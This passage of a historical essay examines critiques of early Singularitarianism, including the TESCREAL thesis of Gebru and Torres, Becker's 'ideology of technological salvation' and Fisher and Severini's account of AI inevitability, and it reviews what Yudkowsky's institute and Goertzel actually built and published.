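Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made a broader political criticism. In 2023 they proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the evidence they have, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

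In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, April 2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. These three claims need different evidence.

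The claim that these movements shared members is largely correct. More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel took part in the Extropians list, and several later helped build rationalist and longtermist institutions and blogs. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment, describes the bundle as "distinct but overlapping communities". Cosmism has the weakest connection to the others. Goertzel wrote a manifesto for it, but Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, protested, "I've never in my life met a cosmist."

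Brennan accepts part of this claim. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree completely about whether to build advanced AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Globaia's digest of the paper includes a warning against that inference. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected more strongly, calling the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with incompatible principles.

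In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres also calls these ideologies a central reason why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI. DeepMind's founders did speak at a Singularity Summit, but this contact does not show how much the ideas mattered compared with scientific ambition or the hope of profit. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the fear of apocalypse drives believers to build AGI first. That describes Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2000 quite well, though the apocalypse he wanted to forestall was a nanotechnological war. It no longer fits his position, since he now wants governments to stop everyone, including his own side, from building AGI.

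In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares still want a controllable superintelligence eventually, and that the utopia it would create would almost certainly mean the end of the human species. The first point is fair, since Yudkowsky still hopes for such a superintelligence. The second depends on whether people who choose to become something else count as extinct. An Extropian would call that change growing up, but it might not stay voluntary for those who preferred to remain as they were.

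The claim of shared guilt is the hardest to establish. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom, then a student, sent the Extropians list a message in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for it in 2023. These facts are good evidence about Huxley and Bostrom, and about what a person could post on the list, but not about every member. Several founders of modern statistics were also eugenicists, and people don't conclude from this that statisticians in general are eugenicists.

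*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, describes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control which people had children, and the second relies on genetic engineering and similar technology to improve them. Singularitarian plans were nothing like the first, and the principle of Globalism ruled out working for a Singularity that only a chosen few would enjoy. The plans were closer to the second, because they aimed to make better minds. Singularitarians also prized intelligence above almost everything. Yudkowsky called it the essence of morality and used it to choose members for his first list. A person who ranks minds this way can easily come to think that less intelligent people matter less, but the Principles do not contain that conclusion, and the principle of Apotheosis offers endless growth to every human being.

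The word "TESCREAL" makes the three claims hard to keep apart. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* quotes Torres as saying that the term was meant for "people we see as deeply problematic" and dangerous. A commenter there objected that this makes the term an accusation. The objection seems right, because anyone who uses the word to identify a person as a member of the overlapping communities also calls that person a eugenicist.

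The science journalist Adam Becker combined the religious and political criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among technology billionaires. He argues that it appeals to them because it reduces every problem to a technical one, justifies endless growth and profit, and promises to free people from all limits, including death. The technical view of problems and the promise of freedom from limits closely fit the early Singularitarians, since Yudkowsky hoped to solve all the world's problems with one machine, but the pursuit of profit does not, since he wanted an AI industry only for the sake of the seed AI.

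### Destiny or choice?

Carrico also accused futurists of treating progress as destiny. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) distinguishes political struggles over technology, which people can win or lose, from the belief that technology advances by its own momentum. Two political scientists at Georgetown University have since made a similar argument centred on the early movement.

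*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists think this change is certain, while weak ones think it is only likely. Fisher and Severini begin their history with the Singularitarians, whose thinking they call a "blueprint" for later experts. They credit Vinge with three reasons for expecting the change: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition that nobody will want to lose. Kurzweil then extended the acceleration back to the Big Bang and called the Singularity humanity's "destiny".

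Predictions like these are older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how, in the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams worked out a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal production. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

They argue that later writers kept the conclusion after dropping the language. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and only 31% of those asked replied. Many respondents may already have held Singularitarian views. This suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the experts were wrong.

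Sceptics can misuse curves too. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, holds that growth always follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to stop at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

The early texts only partly fit the category of strong transformationalism. Vinge had allowed that the Singularity might never happen. In the Principles, Yudkowsky described it as a possible outcome that has causes, rather than an "inevitable destiny" that comes about for moral reasons. Yet under Solidarity he wrote that, if humanity survived, someone would eventually create a greater intelligence "no matter what safeguards are in place", and that even evolution would do so given a million years.

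These passages are consistent if he meant that people were certain to get either a superweapon or a superintelligence, but could still influence which came first. He rejected the idea that history has a purpose, but he was nearly as sure as Kurzweil that nobody could stop technology.

Worley was blunter, telling readers to care about the Singularity because "it is what is going to happen". But in the same FAQ he said that a disaster might prevent it forever, and that if someone built the necessary AI immediately, it would very probably go wrong. He seems to have meant that the Singularity was inevitable unless something destroyed civilisation first, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than the quotation suggests.

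Fisher and Severini warn that believing an outcome is inevitable pressures people to reach it first. Both versions of Singularitarianism had this effect because they made stopping seem pointless. Yudkowsky's current campaign for a ban, however, makes sense only if people can avoid building superintelligence, at least for long enough to learn how to build it safely.

### What did they build and publish?

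Yudkowsky's institute set out to write an AI, so its software is the most direct test of whether Singularitarianism was a technical programme. Its one substantial programming project was Flare. The designers wanted to store programs and data in XML, a format that labels each part of a text, so that a programmer or another program could attach notes to any part of the code without breaking it. This would have suited a seed AI, which has to examine and rewrite itself. But the institute cancelled Flare before it could be used to build a seed AI.

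Goertzel, whom Worley's FAQ names alongside Yudkowsky, had produced more. His company Webmind employed dozens of people to build an AI until the company failed in 2001, and he then developed another system, Novamente. In a message quoted on Carrico's blog, he called five million dollars a fair estimate of the cost to "create Singularity" by developing Novamente further. Utilitarian, though defending the movement, called such statements ridiculous and said that Goertzel had been "visibly miscalibrated for years".

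Some members may have thought success was even closer. According to jimf, who was writing from memory and did not quote the message, a member told SL4 in 2004 that he had almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to code an AI. By jimf's account, nobody there seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of one amateur succeeding was close to zero, and thought any such project would need extraordinary people.

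The group's publications were mostly theory. Yudkowsky's main scientific paper on how to build a mind, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", appeared in a 2007 book that Goertzel co-edited. "Levels of Organization" divides a mind into five levels (code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and proposes how each could support the next. It sketches the design in detail but reports no program that uses it, so a reader could judge only whether the design was plausible. The closest the institute came to an experiment was the AI-box game, whose transcripts Yudkowsky kept secret.

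The group's predictions are easier to check, and the dated ones about seed AI and nanotechnology failed.

In the part of their abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but not an undefined one like AGI, and they recommend working on defined tasks instead. This was a problem for a group whose goal was a mind better than any human's, because they had no agreed way to measure how near they were. But smaller parts of the theory were testable. Yudkowsky claimed that a program that understood its own architecture would get past the point where Eurisko had stalled. A small program that rewrote parts of itself could have given some evidence for or against this claim, but the institute never published one.

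The early Singularitarians had a technical goal and many technical arguments, but very few technical results. Their most useful contribution was probably to pose the problem of Friendly AI, which other researchers could work on without sharing the Singularitarians' hopes or timetable.
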